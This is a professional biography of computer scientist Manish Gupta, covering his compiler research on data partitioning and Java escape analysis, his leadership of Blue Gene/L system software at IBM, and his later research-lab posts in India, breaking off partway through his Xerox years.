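# Manish Gupta: A Professional Biography, from IBM Research to Google DeepMind India

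## Education and compiler research, 1987 to 2001

Manish Gupta is a computer scientist and a Senior Director at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI research division. According to his Google Research profile, he leads teams doing AI research in India and Japan. He spent the first part of his career working on compilers and supercomputer software, including software for IBM's Blue Gene/L, and later ran research laboratories in India for IBM, Xerox and Google.

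He is easy to confuse with another Manish Gupta, a Principal Applied Scientist at Microsoft India in Hyderabad. The other man's Microsoft profile, *Manish Gupta*, lists a master's degree from IIT Bombay in 2007, a summer at IBM's T. J. Watson Research Center in 2010, and a PhD from the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign in 2013. The Google Gupta also has an Illinois PhD, from 1992, and had earlier worked at the Watson center for years. Their fields distinguish them better than their institutions do, since the Microsoft Gupta works on data mining and language processing.

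The vita in Gupta's doctoral thesis, *Automatic Data Partitioning on Distributed Memory Multicomputers* (Gupta, 1992), lists a B.Tech. in computer science and engineering from the Indian Institute of Technology, Delhi, in 1987 and an M.S. from Ohio State University in 1988. He completed his doctorate at Illinois in 1992 under Prithviraj Banerjee. Many short biographies omit Ohio State, but MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Manish Gupta* attributes all three degrees to the man who led software development for Blue Gene/L, although the IBM India job title it gives him is out of date. Gupta had spent a summer at IBM as a student, and after the thesis he joined its Watson center in Yorktown Heights, New York, as a Research Staff Member.

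### Automatic data partitioning

A compiler translates code written by people into instructions that a machine can run. Gupta's thesis dealt with compilers for distributed-memory computers, parallel machines in which each processor directly reaches only its own part of the memory. Such machines are easier to build at large scale than machines with one shared memory, but harder to program. When a processor needs a number stored in another processor's memory, the program has to send it explicitly, a process called message passing. Message passing is slow. By Gupta's figures for his test machine, the Intel iPSC/2, an addition takes 5 microseconds and even a very short message takes at least 350, the time of seventy additions.

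Much therefore depends on data partitioning, the choice of which processor holds which part of a program's data. Most of the compilers Gupta surveyed followed an "owner computes" rule, under which the processor that holds a value does all the arithmetic that updates it. The partitioning thus determines both how the work is divided and how much traffic passes between processors. Reducing traffic can conflict with dividing the work. For example, keeping all the data on one processor eliminates messages but also eliminates parallelism.

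Research compilers such as Fortran D and SUPERB could already generate the messages, but the programmer still had to specify the partitioning. Gupta thought the compiler should choose it too. The best layout differs from machine to machine, so a program with its layout written in is not really portable, and a programmer cannot easily foresee how the compiler's own optimizations will interact with a given layout. He also set out the case for leaving the decision to programmers. They understand their data, array sizes may be unknown until the program runs, and some programs use memory too irregularly for a compiler to analyze. He conceded the point about irregular programs, but held that in regular numerical ones, a compiler can find whatever a good programmer knows about the data from how the loops refer to it.

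The compiler he built to test this, PARADIGM, reads ordinary Fortran 77 programs and produces a layout for every array. It sits on top of Parafrase-2, a system from another Illinois group, which supplies the basic analysis of the program. For each dimension of an array that it splits up, a short formula gives the position of the processor that owns element *i*:

owner(*i*) = ⌊(*i* − offset) / block size⌋, with an optional "mod *N*"

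Here *N* is the number of processors along that dimension, and the brackets mean rounding down. With sixteen columns and four processors, the formula ⌊(*j* − 1)/4⌋ assigns the columns in blocks, so processor 0 gets columns 1 to 4. The formula (*j* − 1) mod 4 assigns them cyclically, so processor 0 gets columns 1, 5, 9 and 13. Block layouts suit calculations between neighbouring elements, while cyclic layouts suit loops that cover a changing part of the array as they run, because each processor keeps a share of the active part.

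A program with several arrays has an enormous number of possible layouts, and even simple versions of the problem are NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. PARADIGM instead collects preferences and settles one question at a time. For each assignment in each loop, it records which layouts would suit that statement. If a statement computes elements of array A from elements of array B, it runs without messages when matching elements share a processor. If a loop could run in parallel, it runs faster when its elements are spread evenly over many processors. Gupta calls these preferences "constraints", though the compiler may override any of them.

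PARADIGM gives each constraint a quality measure, expressed in estimated time. For a yes-or-no constraint, the measure is the extra run time if the layout ignores it. For a constraint on a number, such as how many processors to use along one dimension, it is the run time as a function of that number. PARADIGM computes these estimates from the source program and a table of machine costs, without generating the parallel program.

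PARADIGM then makes its decisions in a fixed order: it lines up the dimensions of the different arrays with one another, picks blocks or cyclic dealing, sets the block size, and arranges the processors. How much a bad alignment slows the program depends on the later choices, so Gupta had the early passes assume plausible defaults, such as blocked layouts and equal numbers of processors in each direction. Only the shape of the processor grid is left for the last pass. The compiler leaves at most two dimensions split, tries 1 × 16, 2 × 8, 4 × 4 and so on, and keeps the shape with the lowest estimated time.

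The routine tred2, from the Eispack library, is an example of how this settles a conflict. Some of its statements favour aligning a one-dimensional array, D, with the rows of a matrix, and others favour aligning it with the columns. Gupta remarks that even an experienced programmer might not see which is better. PARADIGM chose the rows. It then had to choose between dealing the rows out to processors cyclically and dividing them into blocks. For 512-by-512 matrices on 16 processors, the constraints favouring cyclic distribution added up to 316.5 seconds, against 0.134 seconds for blocks. In runs on the machine, the layout PARADIGM chose was faster than the three alternatives Gupta tried at that size. At half the size and with fewer than 16 processors, a column layout was slightly faster.

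The smallest test program, Jacobi, allows a closer check. It repeatedly replaces each element of an *n*-by-*n* grid with a weighted average of itself and its four neighbours. Sixteen processors can divide the grid by columns, so that each holds a vertical strip and needs two exchanges of *n* words per cycle. Or they can divide it both ways, into a 4 × 4 pattern of tiles, with four exchanges of *n*/4 words. Tiles move half as much data but take twice as many exchanges, each with its own start-up cost, so strips should win on small grids and tiles on large ones. Gupta's measured times, in seconds, follow that pattern:

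| Layout | *n* = 64 | *n* = 128 | *n* = 256 | *n* = 512 | *n* = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Columns, blocked | 1.28 | 4.10 | 15.39 | 64.43 | 257.84 |
| Both ways, blocked | 1.45 | 4.12 | 14.87 | 59.66 | 243.24 |
| Columns, cyclic | 1.66 | 5.82 | 23.29 | 96.64 | 386.94 |
| Both ways, cyclic | 2.15 | 7.33 | 28.72 | 113.66 | out of memory |

PARADIGM predicted that tiles would become faster than columns at *n* = 1,024. On the machine, they did so at 256, after a near tie at 128. Gupta attributed the difference to a slightly inaccurate cost function for the exchanges. The error added little to the running time. At *n* = 512, where PARADIGM still favoured columns, the run took 8% longer than it would have with tiles. Distributing the columns cyclically would have lengthened it by a further 50%, but PARADIGM avoided this by choosing blocks at every size.

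The experiments were small, as Gupta acknowledged in his thesis. He reported layouts for six programs but timed only three, because the compilers that could turn such layouts into parallel code were mostly still under development and he had to write the parallel versions by hand. The timings therefore show that PARADIGM's choice usually beat a few alternatives he thought reasonable, but not that it was the best available. The method handled only regular programs, which excluded those using sparse matrices or unstructured grids. Each array kept one layout for the whole program, even where changing it partway through would make the program faster. PARADIGM also could not analyze across procedure calls, and its estimates ignored network congestion and the behaviour of each processor's cache.

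### Escape analysis for Java

At IBM, Gupta moved on to the performance of Java, and the Indian National Academy of Engineering's page on him, INAE's *Expert Profile View*, lists optimizations for Java virtual machines among his main contributions. One result of that period, presented in *Escape Analysis for Java* (Choi, Gupta and colleagues, 1999), is still in everyday use. The paper addresses which parts of a running program can reach a given piece of data, a question close to that of his thesis. Gupta wrote it with Jong-Deok Choi, Mauricio Serrano, Vugranam Sreedhar and Sam Midkiff, all then at the Watson center with him, and it does not specify what each of them contributed.

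Java places every new object on the heap, a common pool of memory, where it stays until the garbage collector finds that nothing uses it any more. Every object also has a lock, so that two threads (strands of a program that run at the same time) cannot interfere with each other while using it. Heap storage and locking both take time, and many objects need neither. An object that never outlives the method call that created it can be stored on the stack, memory that the call releases automatically when it returns. Locking is unnecessary if only one thread can ever reach the object.

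An object escapes a method call if it may outlive that call, and it escapes a thread if another thread may access it. Compilers use escape analysis to find the objects that do neither before the program runs. If the analysis can't rule out an escape, the compiler must assume there is one, because putting an object on the stack when other code still uses it after the call ends would break the program.

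In this example, one object escapes and the other does not:

```java
class Point { int x, y; }

class Demo {
    static Point last;

    static int sum(int x, int y) {
        Point a = new Point();
        a.x = x;
        a.y = y;
        Point b = new Point();
        last = b;
        return a.x + a.y;
    }
}
```

No code outside `sum` ever uses the object that `a` refers to. But after `sum` has returned, any thread may reach the object that `b` refers to by reading `last`, which is a static field, in effect a global variable.

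To find this out, Choi and colleagues have the compiler build a connection graph. Its nodes are the objects, the variables that refer to them, and the objects' fields. An edge from a variable to an object means the variable may point to that object. A "deferred" edge between two variables records a copy such as `p = q`, and a third kind of edge connects an object to its fields. The compiler makes one object node for each `new` statement, however often the statement runs, so one escaping object disqualifies every object that statement creates.

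The compiler then follows edges from the static fields and thread objects, marking everything it can reach as GlobalEscape. Next, it follows edges from the method's arguments and marks whatever else it can reach as ArgEscape, which means these objects outlive the method but stay within the thread. The remaining objects are NoEscape. In the example, a path runs from `last` through `b` to the second `Point`, which becomes GlobalEscape, and the first `Point` stays NoEscape. The compiler can put a NoEscape object on the stack and remove its lock. An ArgEscape object must stay on the heap, but the compiler can still remove its lock. A GlobalEscape object stays on the heap and keeps its lock.

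Real programs consist of many small methods that call one another, and analyzing each method again for every caller would take a lot of computation. The compiler therefore reduces each method's graph to the part that can affect a caller and reuses that summary at every call. Placeholder nodes, which the paper calls phantom nodes, represent objects that the method receives from outside.

Gupta and his coauthors tested this on ten Java programs in an IBM compiler. In the median program, 19% of objects could be put on the stack, and in three programs more than 70% could. The compiler removed between 11% and 92% of lock operations, with a median of 51%. Run time fell by 2% to 23%. The abstract gives a median of 7%, but the ten percentages in the results have a median of 6%. One of those ten, for the business benchmark pbob, measures extra transactions in a fixed period rather than run time.

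These percentages cover only objects that the programs' own code created, not those created by Java's standard libraries, according to a longer version of the paper, *Stack Allocation and Synchronization Optimizations for Java Using Escape Analysis* (Choi, Gupta and colleagues, 2002). In some programs, these objects were a small share of the total. The benchmark jacorb's own code created some 103,000 of its roughly 48 million objects, and the program ran 6% faster. The largest speedup was 23%, for jgl, whose own code created more than nine tenths of its objects. Most of the savings came from the locks, because the test programs used little memory and garbage collection had taken little of their running time.

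Choi and colleagues believed that they were the first to use escape analysis to remove locks. At least three other papers at the same conference, in November 1999, dealt with escape analysis or needless locking in Java. In one of them, *Compositional Pointer and Escape Analysis for Java Programs*, Whaley and Rinard of MIT removed 24% to 67% of lock operations on their benchmarks and found that 22% to 95% of objects could go on the stack. The IBM and MIT figures come from different programs, so they are little help in judging which analysis is better. Both analyses build a graph for each method and a summary for its callers, but Whaley and Rinard put more weight on incomplete programs. Their graphs distinguish references created inside the code under analysis from those created elsewhere, so the compiler can skip a method, treat whatever the program passes to it as escaping, and refine the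 result if it analyzes that method later. The IBM group could also make worst-case assumptions about a method it had not analyzed, but its experiments used a compiler that does all its work before the program starts. The MIT analysis already ran inside a dynamic compiler, which works while the program runs.

### Use in OpenJDK

The IBM paper found its lasting use in dynamic compilation. OpenJDK, the open-source implementation of Java, includes the HotSpot virtual machine, whose optimizing compiler, C2, translates frequently used methods while a program runs. In *Escape Analysis*, a note on the OpenJDK wiki, Kozlov (2009) identified the paper as the source of C2's algorithm. C2 builds the paper's connection graph, uses the same three escape states, and removes locks from every object that does not escape globally.

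For a NoEscape object, C2 tries scalar replacement, which replaces the object with separate local variables for its fields. It does not put the object itself on the stack. In the example above, `a` would disappear and leave two integers. Some of those variables may still end up in stack memory, which is one reason people describe the result as stack allocation, as Aleksey Shipilev points out in a discussion of the virtual machine's internals. In practice, scalar replacement applies to fewer objects than stack allocation could, because it works only where the compiler can account for every use of every field.

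This division has lasted. C2's source file for the analysis (Oracle, 2005), whose copyright line now runs to 2026, still cites the 1999 paper, though it misspells two of the five authors' names. A May 2021 message to the OpenJDK developers' mailing list, *RFC, C2 Partial Escape Analysis*, noted that C2 had no stack allocation and that IBM's J9 virtual machine did. A later, undated OpenJDK review, *HotSpot Escape Analysis and Scalar Replacement Status*, also noted that HotSpot lacked stack allocation. In the most recent account, *CoSSJIT* (Anand, Sundaresan and colleagues, 2025), HotSpot still uses the connection graph for scalar replacement, while OpenJ9, a virtual machine that IBM engineers work on, allocates objects on the stack.

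C2's analysis across method calls also came from a different source, a paper by Kotzmann and Mössenböck, according to the OpenJDK review. It does not analyze methods longer than 150 bytes. In the review's measurements on two standard benchmark suites, about 35% of the methods that C2 compiled were candidates, meaning that they created objects or used locks, and only about 13% of those candidates benefited. In about 80% of the candidates, the analysis classified every object as escaping. A smaller obstacle was that C2 could not replace an object when a variable might refer to either of two allocations, depending on which branch was taken. That has since changed at least in part. Microsoft (2024) called this the most prominent case its engineers had found, and Microsoft's *Improving OpenJDK Scalar Replacement* presents the improvement they contributed to C2.

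According to the review, the 80% probably has a lot to do with which version of the 1999 algorithm C2 adopted. The paper offered a flow-sensitive version, which follows the order of a program's statements, and a simpler flow-insensitive one, which ignores it. Choi and colleagues had found little difference between the two in how many objects could go on the stack, and C2 uses the simpler one. If an object escapes on one rarely used branch, C2 treats it as escaping everywhere. The flow-sensitive version would not have fixed this, because it merges the graphs again where branches meet. Graal, a newer Java compiler, delays creating the object until the program enters the branch where it escapes, which the 1999 design did not attempt.

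## System software for the Blue Gene/L supercomputer, 2001 to 2006

From 2001 to 2006, Gupta was a Senior Manager at the Watson center. According to a biography on a University of Toronto website, written while he held the post, he ran the Emerging System Software department and led development of system software for IBM's Blue Gene project. System software includes the operating systems, communication libraries and control programs that let applications use a machine. The first Blue Gene machine, Blue Gene/L, was a joint project of IBM and the US Department of Energy, which installed it at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California.

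### Many slow processors

While most supercomputer designers of the time used the most powerful processors they could get, Blue Gene/L used a far larger number of slow, low-power ones. In an interview with the computing society ACM (2021), Gupta credited this approach to Alan Gara, the chief architect. According to the IEEE Computer Society, Gara joined the Watson center in 1999 and was technical leader for three generations of Blue Gene.

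The argument for slow processors, as Gara, Blumrich and colleagues, in *Overview of the Blue Gene/L system architecture*, set it out, starts from cooling:

performance per rack = performance per watt × watts per rack

Air can carry only about 20 kilowatts of heat away from a rack, so a denser machine has to do more computing per watt. Gara's group found that IBM's small embedded PowerPC processors did 2 to 10 times as much computing per watt as fast, high-power ones. The group planned a machine with a peak of 360 teraflops (trillions of arithmetic operations per second). With conventional processors, it would have drawn more than 10 megawatts, about as much as 11,000 American households.

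Each Blue Gene/L node had two processors running at 700 MHz and its own memory, usually 512 MB. The full machine had 65,536 nodes, or 131,072 processors, in 64 racks. It was a distributed-memory computer, like those in Gupta's thesis, so its programs relied on message passing.

Using slow processors works only if a single program can run on a great many of them at once, which depended heavily on the software. According to Gupta, existing supercomputers "invariably" ran into scaling problems beyond about 2,000 processors, and many experts expected Blue Gene to fail or to run only a few specially written programs. "Invariably" is a little strong, since the Earth Simulator, the Japanese machine that Blue Gene/L overtook, had 5,120 processors and reached 88% of its theoretical peak on the Linpack benchmark, going by the figures in TOP500's *November 2005* (2005). But Linpack, which solves a large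 system of linear equations, is easier to spread over many processors than most scientific programs.

### How the software worked

IBM divided the software the same way as the hardware. Compute nodes ran applications, I/O nodes handled files and external communication, and a separate conventional computer called the service node controlled both. *Designing a Highly-Scalable Operating System* (Moreira, Brutman and colleagues, 2006) gives the fullest description of the operating systems.

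The kernel, or core of the operating system, on the compute nodes took up only 1 MB of memory. When a job started, it set aside memory for the program, loaded it, and gave it control of the processor. After that, the kernel was meant to "stay out of the way". Each processor ran a single process whose memory stayed at fixed addresses, so unlike an ordinary kernel, it did not switch the processor between programs or move memory contents to and from disk. The kernel itself handled simple system calls (requests from a program to the operating system), such as reading the clock. It forwarded calls involving files to an I/O node and returned an error for those it did not support. It supported 68 of Linux's system calls and 18 of its own.

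The I/O nodes used the same chip but ran Linux. A diagram in IBM's *The Evolution of the Blue Gene/L Supercomputer* (2005) shows 1,024 of them, each serving 64 compute nodes. On every I/O node, a program called CIOD, the control and I/O daemon, acted for its compute nodes. When an application saved results to a file, the request took this route:

1. The application made an ordinary `write` system call.
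2. The compute node's kernel intercepted the call, packed the details and the data into a message, and sent it to the I/O node over an internal network.
3. CIOD unpacked the message and made the same `write` call again, this time to Linux on the I/O node.
4. Linux passed the data over Ethernet to a file server, which stored it on disk.
5. When the call finished, CIOD sent the result back to the kernel, which returned it to the waiting application.

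The compute nodes therefore needed no file-system code, and the file servers had 1,024 clients instead of 65,536. But each CIOD served many nodes, so if it waited indefinitely on one request, all the others would wait too. This became a problem when IBM added network connections, where data may take any length of time to arrive. The developers had CIOD queue such requests and check on them between other tasks.

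The nodes had no disks or permanent memory, so the control system, which ran on the service node, had to set them up from scratch. It marked off a partition, a block of nodes electrically isolated from the rest, and worked out the routes for messages within it. Then it loaded an operating system into every node, along with a short record of that node's position and settings. Partitions came in multiples of 512 compute nodes, and each ran one job at a time.

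Limiting each partition to one program at a time made communication faster. *The Blue Gene/L Supercomputer* (Moreira and Salapura, 2007) explains that a program with a partition to itself could not interfere with other jobs, so IBM could let it use the network hardware directly. Programs communicated through the Message Passing Interface (MPI), the standard set of commands that parallel scientific programs use to exchange data. On Blue Gene/L, the MPI library ran as part of the application and could send a message without involving the kernel. Most messages travelled over a three-dimensional grid of links whose opposite faces were joined. For operations that involved every node, such as adding up one number from each, a second network did the arithmetic as the data passed through.

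When starting a job, users chose how to use each node's second processor. In coprocessor mode, one process had all 511 MB of available memory, and the second processor handled its communication. In virtual node mode, each processor ran its own process with 255 MB of memory and handled both its computing and its messaging. This doubled the number of processors available for computing but halved the memory per process, so it did not suit programs that needed a lot of memory. The hardware did not keep the two processors' caches consistent, which made it hard to run one operating system on both. On the I/O nodes, Linux used one processor and left the other idle.

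### Interference and scaling

Many scientific programs alternate between computing and exchanging data, and the nodes wait for one another at each exchange. Ordinary operating systems occasionally interrupt programs to run background tasks. These interruptions hardly matter on a single computer, but on a large parallel machine a delay on any node can hold up all the others.

An illustration with invented numbers shows how quickly this grows. Suppose each node has a 1 in 100,000 chance of an interruption during one step of a program, independently of the others, and no node can go on until the slowest has finished. With *N* nodes, the chance of a delay in any given step is

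1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^*N*

This comes to about 1% for 1,000 nodes and about 48% for 65,536. If a simpler kernel makes interruptions ten times rarer, the figure for 65,536 nodes falls to about 6%.

IBM's designers knew that this had happened on real machines. Moreira and colleagues cite a 2003 paper in which Petrini, Kerbyson and Pakin identified interference from system software as a major cause of lost performance on ASCI Q, a supercomputer with 8,192 processors. IBM's clearest measurements are for Blue Gene/P, the successor to Blue Gene/L. In *Experiences with a Lightweight Supercomputer Kernel* (2010), Giampapa, Gooding and colleagues timed a short calculation 12,000 times on the same hardware under two operating systems. The times varied by less than 0.006% under the small kernel, but by more than 5% under Linux on three of the node's four processors, even though the testers had suspended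 every background process they could.

On Blue Gene/L itself, Moreira and colleagues compared the kernel with Linux by running six standard benchmarks on a single node:

| Benchmark | Small kernel (seconds) | Linux (seconds) | Extra time under Linux |
|---|---|---|---|
| IS | 5.7 | 23.0 | 303% |
| SP | 375.0 | 517.4 | 38% |
| LU | 380.3 | 504.0 | 33% |
| CG | 27.1 | 32.3 | 19% |
| BT | 522.6 | 613.0 | 17% |
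| EP | 172.6 | 177.2 | 3% |

These differences come mainly from how the two kernels handled memory addresses, and have little to do with interference. A processor looks up memory addresses in a small built-in table. Under the small kernel, this table covered the node's entire memory, whereas Linux had to keep refilling it while the program ran. IS, which sorts integers and accesses memory almost at random, was affected most.

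Results on the whole machine were also good. In tests of Flash, an astrophysics program, the problem size grew with the number of processors, so the run time should ideally have stayed constant. Of the systems compared, only the Blue Gene/L machines achieved this. Miranda, a fluid-dynamics program, ran a problem of fixed size, and its speed increased almost in proportion to the number of processors between 8,192 and 65,536. Moreira and Salapura reported that Linpack scaled almost linearly up to all 65,536 nodes and reached more than 75% of the machine's peak. They also reported more than 200 teraflops, over half the peak, for Qbox, which uses quantum mechanics to simulate molecules and is a better guide to scientific use than Linpack.

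It is harder to tell how much of this came from the kernel. The machines in the Flash comparison also had different processors and networks, and Moreira and colleagues gave the MPI library part of the credit. A 2008 study by Shmueli and colleagues, which examined the effect of replacing Blue Gene/L's kernel with Linux, suggests that a special kernel was not strictly necessary. According to Giampapa and colleagues' summary, Linux could be made to scale if its developers changed its memory management, removed some background programs and synchronized the rest. Still, a kernel that does little is quicker to write and test, which helped a development team 10% to 20% of the size of a normal IBM server team.

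### The objection about missing functions

On Blue Gene/L's lightweight kernel, a program could not start a second process with the standard `fork` call or treat a file as part of its memory. At first it also could not open network connections, and every node in a job had to run the same program. Giampapa and colleagues, who work on the kernel at IBM, conceded that the Blue Gene/L version had supported the common view that lightweight kernels offer too few functions and an unfamiliar programming environment.

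IBM held in 2006 that scientific programs very rarely needed the missing calls. When one did, either its programmers changed it or IBM added the call. ASTRON, the Dutch radio astronomy foundation, wanted to process live signals from its LOFAR telescope, so IBM added network connections, but only those that the Blue Gene program initiated. IBM then let different nodes run different programs, at the request of the US National Center for Atmospheric Research. That design began as a prototype at the Watson center and let each node switch programs once per job, according to McCarthy and Gooding (2006), in *BG/L Compute Node Kernel*.

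IBM addressed the lack of Linux functions more fully in Blue Gene/P, which appeared in 2007, after Gupta had moved to India. Its kernel was still small, but IBM added the few system calls that Linux's standard C library depends on and could then use the library unmodified. This let programs use standard threads, Python, and libraries that load at run time. One test program, UMT, ran without modification even though it is driven by a Python script. Giampapa and colleagues concluded that a lightweight kernel need not lack Linux functions.

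The paper qualifies that conclusion by listing what was still missing. Programs could not use `fork`, so a shell script could not launch a series of them on a compute node. Memory was split evenly between the processes on a node, even if one needed more than its share, and low-priority threads could not run in the background. The paper accepts that some applications need a more complete Linux, but by 2010 the objection was much weaker for the conventional numerical programs IBM had built the machine to run.

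### Rankings and the Earth Simulator

A half-rack prototype of Blue Gene/L entered the TOP500 list of the fastest supercomputers at number 73 in November 2003. By August 2004 IBM had eight racks of the final design running at its plant in Rochester, Minnesota. They achieved 36.01 teraflops on Linpack, just above the Earth Simulator's 35.86, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Lab's new BlueGene/L re-establishes U.S. dominance in supercomputers*. With sixteen racks and 70.72 teraflops, Blue Gene/L took first place in TOP500's *November 2004* (2004). It doubled in size twice in the following year and reached 280.6 teraflops in November 2005, when no other system had passed 100. It led seven lists in a row, according to TOP500's *No. 1 system from November 2004 to November 2007*. *IBM Blue Gene Supercomputer* (Gara and Moreira, 2011) records that the Livermore machine eventually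 grew to 104 racks.

The TOP500 ranks machines by Linpack alone. The HPC Challenge, which began in 2005, also tested how fast a machine could update random locations in memory, stream data from memory, and compute a Fourier transform, according to HPCwire's *HPC Challenge Competition Announced* (2005). Random updates and Fourier transforms depend heavily on communication between nodes, which Linpack tests much less. The Livermore team won all four performance awards with Blue Gene/L, and IBM tied with Cray for a further award for elegant programming, according to HPC Challenge. Gupta told ACM that the machine "unexpectedly" came first in all the HPC Challenge benchmarks that year, which is true of the four that carried awards, though the full suite had others. Blue Gene/L won the same four awards again in 2006, with more than twice the runner-up's speed on the Fourier transform.

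In the same interview, Gupta said that Blue Gene/L used about 1/100 of the power and floor space of the Earth Simulator. The published figures support this only in part:

| Blue Gene/L system | Floor space, relative to the Earth Simulator | Power, relative to the Earth Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Machine tested in 2004 | 320 against 32,500 square feet (about 1/100) | 216 against 6,000 kW (about 1/28) |
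| Full machine, as forecast in 2004 | 1/10 | 1/6 |
| Full machine, as listed in November 2005 | not listed | 1,433 against 3,200 kW (about 1/2.2) |

The first two rows come from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2004) and the last from TOP500, which gives a much lower power figure for the Earth Simulator. eWeek's *IBM Claims Its Supercomputer Is Worlds Fastest* confirms that the machine IBM tested occupied 320 square feet and used 216 kilowatts. At 27.5 kilowatts per rack, this must have been the eight-rack system, which was about as fast as the Earth Simulator. Gupta's 1/100 is therefore right for the floor space of a Blue Gene/L of equal speed but overstates the power saving, and neither figure fits the full machine at Livermore. That machine, however, was nearly eight times as fast as the Earth Simulator and, by TOP500's figures, did about 17 times as much computing per watt.

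### Credit for the work

At its peak, the whole project employed more than 100 people. Most worked in Yorktown Heights and Rochester, with others in Raleigh, Haifa, Delhi and Bangalore. Gupta led the software team. IIT Delhi's *Distinguished Alumni Awards* also credits him with helping turn Blue Gene/L from a research project into a commercial product.

Gupta and 22 others wrote *Blue Gene/L programming and operating environment*, a 2005 paper in an IBM journal on the machine's software. The names after the first author, José Moreira, are in alphabetical order, so Gupta's position does not show his share of the work. He also coauthored a 2004 paper on the machine's performance, with Gara and others, and a 2005 paper on its power use. He is not among the 13 authors listed on *Designing a Highly-Scalable Operating System*, which IBM issued in August 2006, four months after he started a new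 job in India. IBM's accounts of the kernel, the I/O nodes and the control system do not attribute any specific component to him.

Blue Gene also earned IBM the National Medal of Technology and Innovation, the highest US honour for technological achievement. USPTO's *2008 Laureates* lists the company in the 2008 class, for Blue Gene's "systems architecture, design, and software". President Barack Obama presented the medals at the White House on October 7, 2009, and IBM was the only company to receive one that year, according to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *President Obama Honors IBM's Blue Gene Supercomputer with National Medal of Technology*. IBM's chief executive, Sam Palmisano, accepted the company's medal. Gupta supplied the information for his INAE profile, which includes the medal among his awards but states that it went to IBM.

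IBM gave Gupta an Outstanding Technical Achievement Award for Blue Gene and invited him to a corporate recognition event. IIT Delhi mentions two IBM awards, an Outstanding Innovation Award and a team award, for his combined work on Blue Gene, Java and compilers. According to the INAE profile, the Innovation Award was for escape analysis.

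## Research laboratories, a startup and academic posts in India

Gupta moved to India in April 2006. For the next thirteen years he mostly ran laboratories, and then a company, and published little research of his own. INAE, relying on details he supplied, lists these posts before he joined Google:

| Post | Dates |
|---|---|
| Chief Technology Officer, IBM India Systems and Technology Lab | April 2006 to May 2008 |
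| Director, IBM Research India | February 2010 to September 2012 |
| Managing Director, Technology Division, Goldman Sachs India | October 2012 to May 2013 |
| Vice President and Director, Xerox Research Centre India | June 2013 to 2016 |
| Co-founder and CEO, VideoKen | January 2017 to August 2019 |

The list has a gap from May 2008 to February 2010, when Gupta was probably associate director of the IBM research lab he later headed. Only Stackforce, a site that profiles technology professionals, gives that title, but there is better evidence for where he worked. The computer science bibliography dblp lists him at IBM Research India from 2008 in its entry *Manish Gupta 0002*. *Challenges and Opportunities for Innovations in IT based Services*, the announcement of a talk he gave in 2010 at JIIT, a technology institute in Noida, also mentions earlier senior positions at the lab.

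Several biographies also call him Chief Technologist of IBM India/South Asia. He seems to have held that title while he was director, not during the gap. Guruduth Banavar was both chief technologist and director of the lab in June 2009, when Parashar (2009) interviewed him for *The Financial Express*, and Gupta had both jobs by 2010.

### IBM's laboratories in India

The Systems and Technology Lab in Bangalore belonged to IBM's hardware business. There is little public record of Gupta's two years there, and his publications from the period still concern Blue Gene/L. In one, from late 2006, Hiroshi Akiba and 17 coauthors, including Gupta, used the machine to simulate the effects of dropping a mobile phone. The paper was a finalist for the Gordon Bell Prize, an award for high-performance computing.

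IBM Research India had sites in Delhi and Bangalore. CIOL's *IBM Appoints New Director for Research Lab in India* reports that Daniel Dias, an earlier director, called it the youngest of IBM's eight research labs. Banavar told Parashar that the lab combined long-term exploratory research with shorter projects for particular industries. Its main fields were software, high-performance computing, analytics, information management and services.

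Gupta described his plans for the lab in an interview with Bahri (2010) for the magazine *Business & Economy*. IBM made what it called "big bets" on technologies, usually $100 million over five years, and his lab was leading the one on the mobile web. He said IBM had never before asked a lab outside the United States to lead a big bet. One reason was the Indian phone market, where operators made money on about $5 of revenue per user while American operators lost money on $50. The operator Bharti, an IBM client, had more than 100 million subscribers, and IBM had already planned for its growth past 200 million.

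Gupta also said that a research project had to earn or save IBM at least $10 million to count as a business accomplishment, and that the two higher grades required $100 million and $1 billion. IBM recognized scientific impact separately. In earlier days, he said, researchers "would do what they wanted to do" and competitors sometimes reached the market first. He cited the relational database, which Edgar Codd invented at IBM, and said Oracle made the most money from it. These claims about the lab's standing and methods are Gupta's own.

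The lab's work on the mobile web included Spoken Web, a voice counterpart to the World Wide Web that people could use over an ordinary phone call. Most Indian handsets at the time were basic, few subscribers could afford mobile data, and about 30% of the population could not read. A user called a "voicesite" and navigated it through an interactive voice response system, the technology behind automated phone menus. "Voicelinks" replaced hyperlinks, and a protocol for transferring speech replaced HTTP. Users could also record their own material, and they posted matrimonial advertisements and election speeches. The state of Karnataka had an employment service based on the system. It remained unclear who would run such a network or how it would pay for itself.

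Gupta promoted Spoken Web, but the work began before he became director, since Banavar was already citing it in June 2009. Gupta's 2010 conference keynote on it is the only publication that dblp lists for him between 2009 and 2021. The number of papers credited to him in his biographies also hardly changed, from over 70 in JIIT's 2010 announcement to about 75 today.

The lab also worked on cheap acoustic sensors that could detect from the sound of a road whether traffic was stuck, moving or flowing smoothly. Countries such as Sweden and Singapore used video to monitor traffic, but this was hard to do in India because few drivers kept to their lanes. For call centres, the lab built software that scored customers' emotions from their words and the sound of their voices. Companies had relied on supervisors who listened to a sample of calls. With a score for every call, companies could find unhappy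 customers and contact them.

Gupta left IBM for Goldman Sachs India in October 2012 and stayed there until May 2013. His biographies give his title but do not describe his work there.

### Xerox Research Centre India

Gupta next joined Xerox, which sold business services as well as copiers and printers. He started in June 2013, and Xerox (2013) announced the appointment in August. Xerox's centre in Bangalore looked for technology that the company could use or sell in emerging markets, in fields such as banking, transport, health care and education. Gupta reported to Sophie Vandebroek, Xerox's chief technology officer. His duties included partnerships with outside organizations, which Xerox called "open innovation".

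One project from his time there later became the basis of his company. By 2015 tens of thousands of hours of educational video were online, but a student who wanted one topic often had to search through a whole lecture. Arijit Biswas, Ankit Gandhi and Om Deshmukh, researchers at the centre, wanted to give each video a table of contents like a textbook's.

In *Topic Transition in Educational Videos Using Visually Salient Words*, Gandhi, Biswas and Deshmukh describe a program that uses the words on screen to find where a video changes topic. The program gives each word a saliency score, which measures how much it stands out, and uses the words and their scores to find the changes. A word in a slide's heading, for instance, should score higher than one in a footnote. The score combines several visual features, and the program learns how to weigh them with a Rank-SVM, a machine-learning method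 that learns from examples which items should rank above others.

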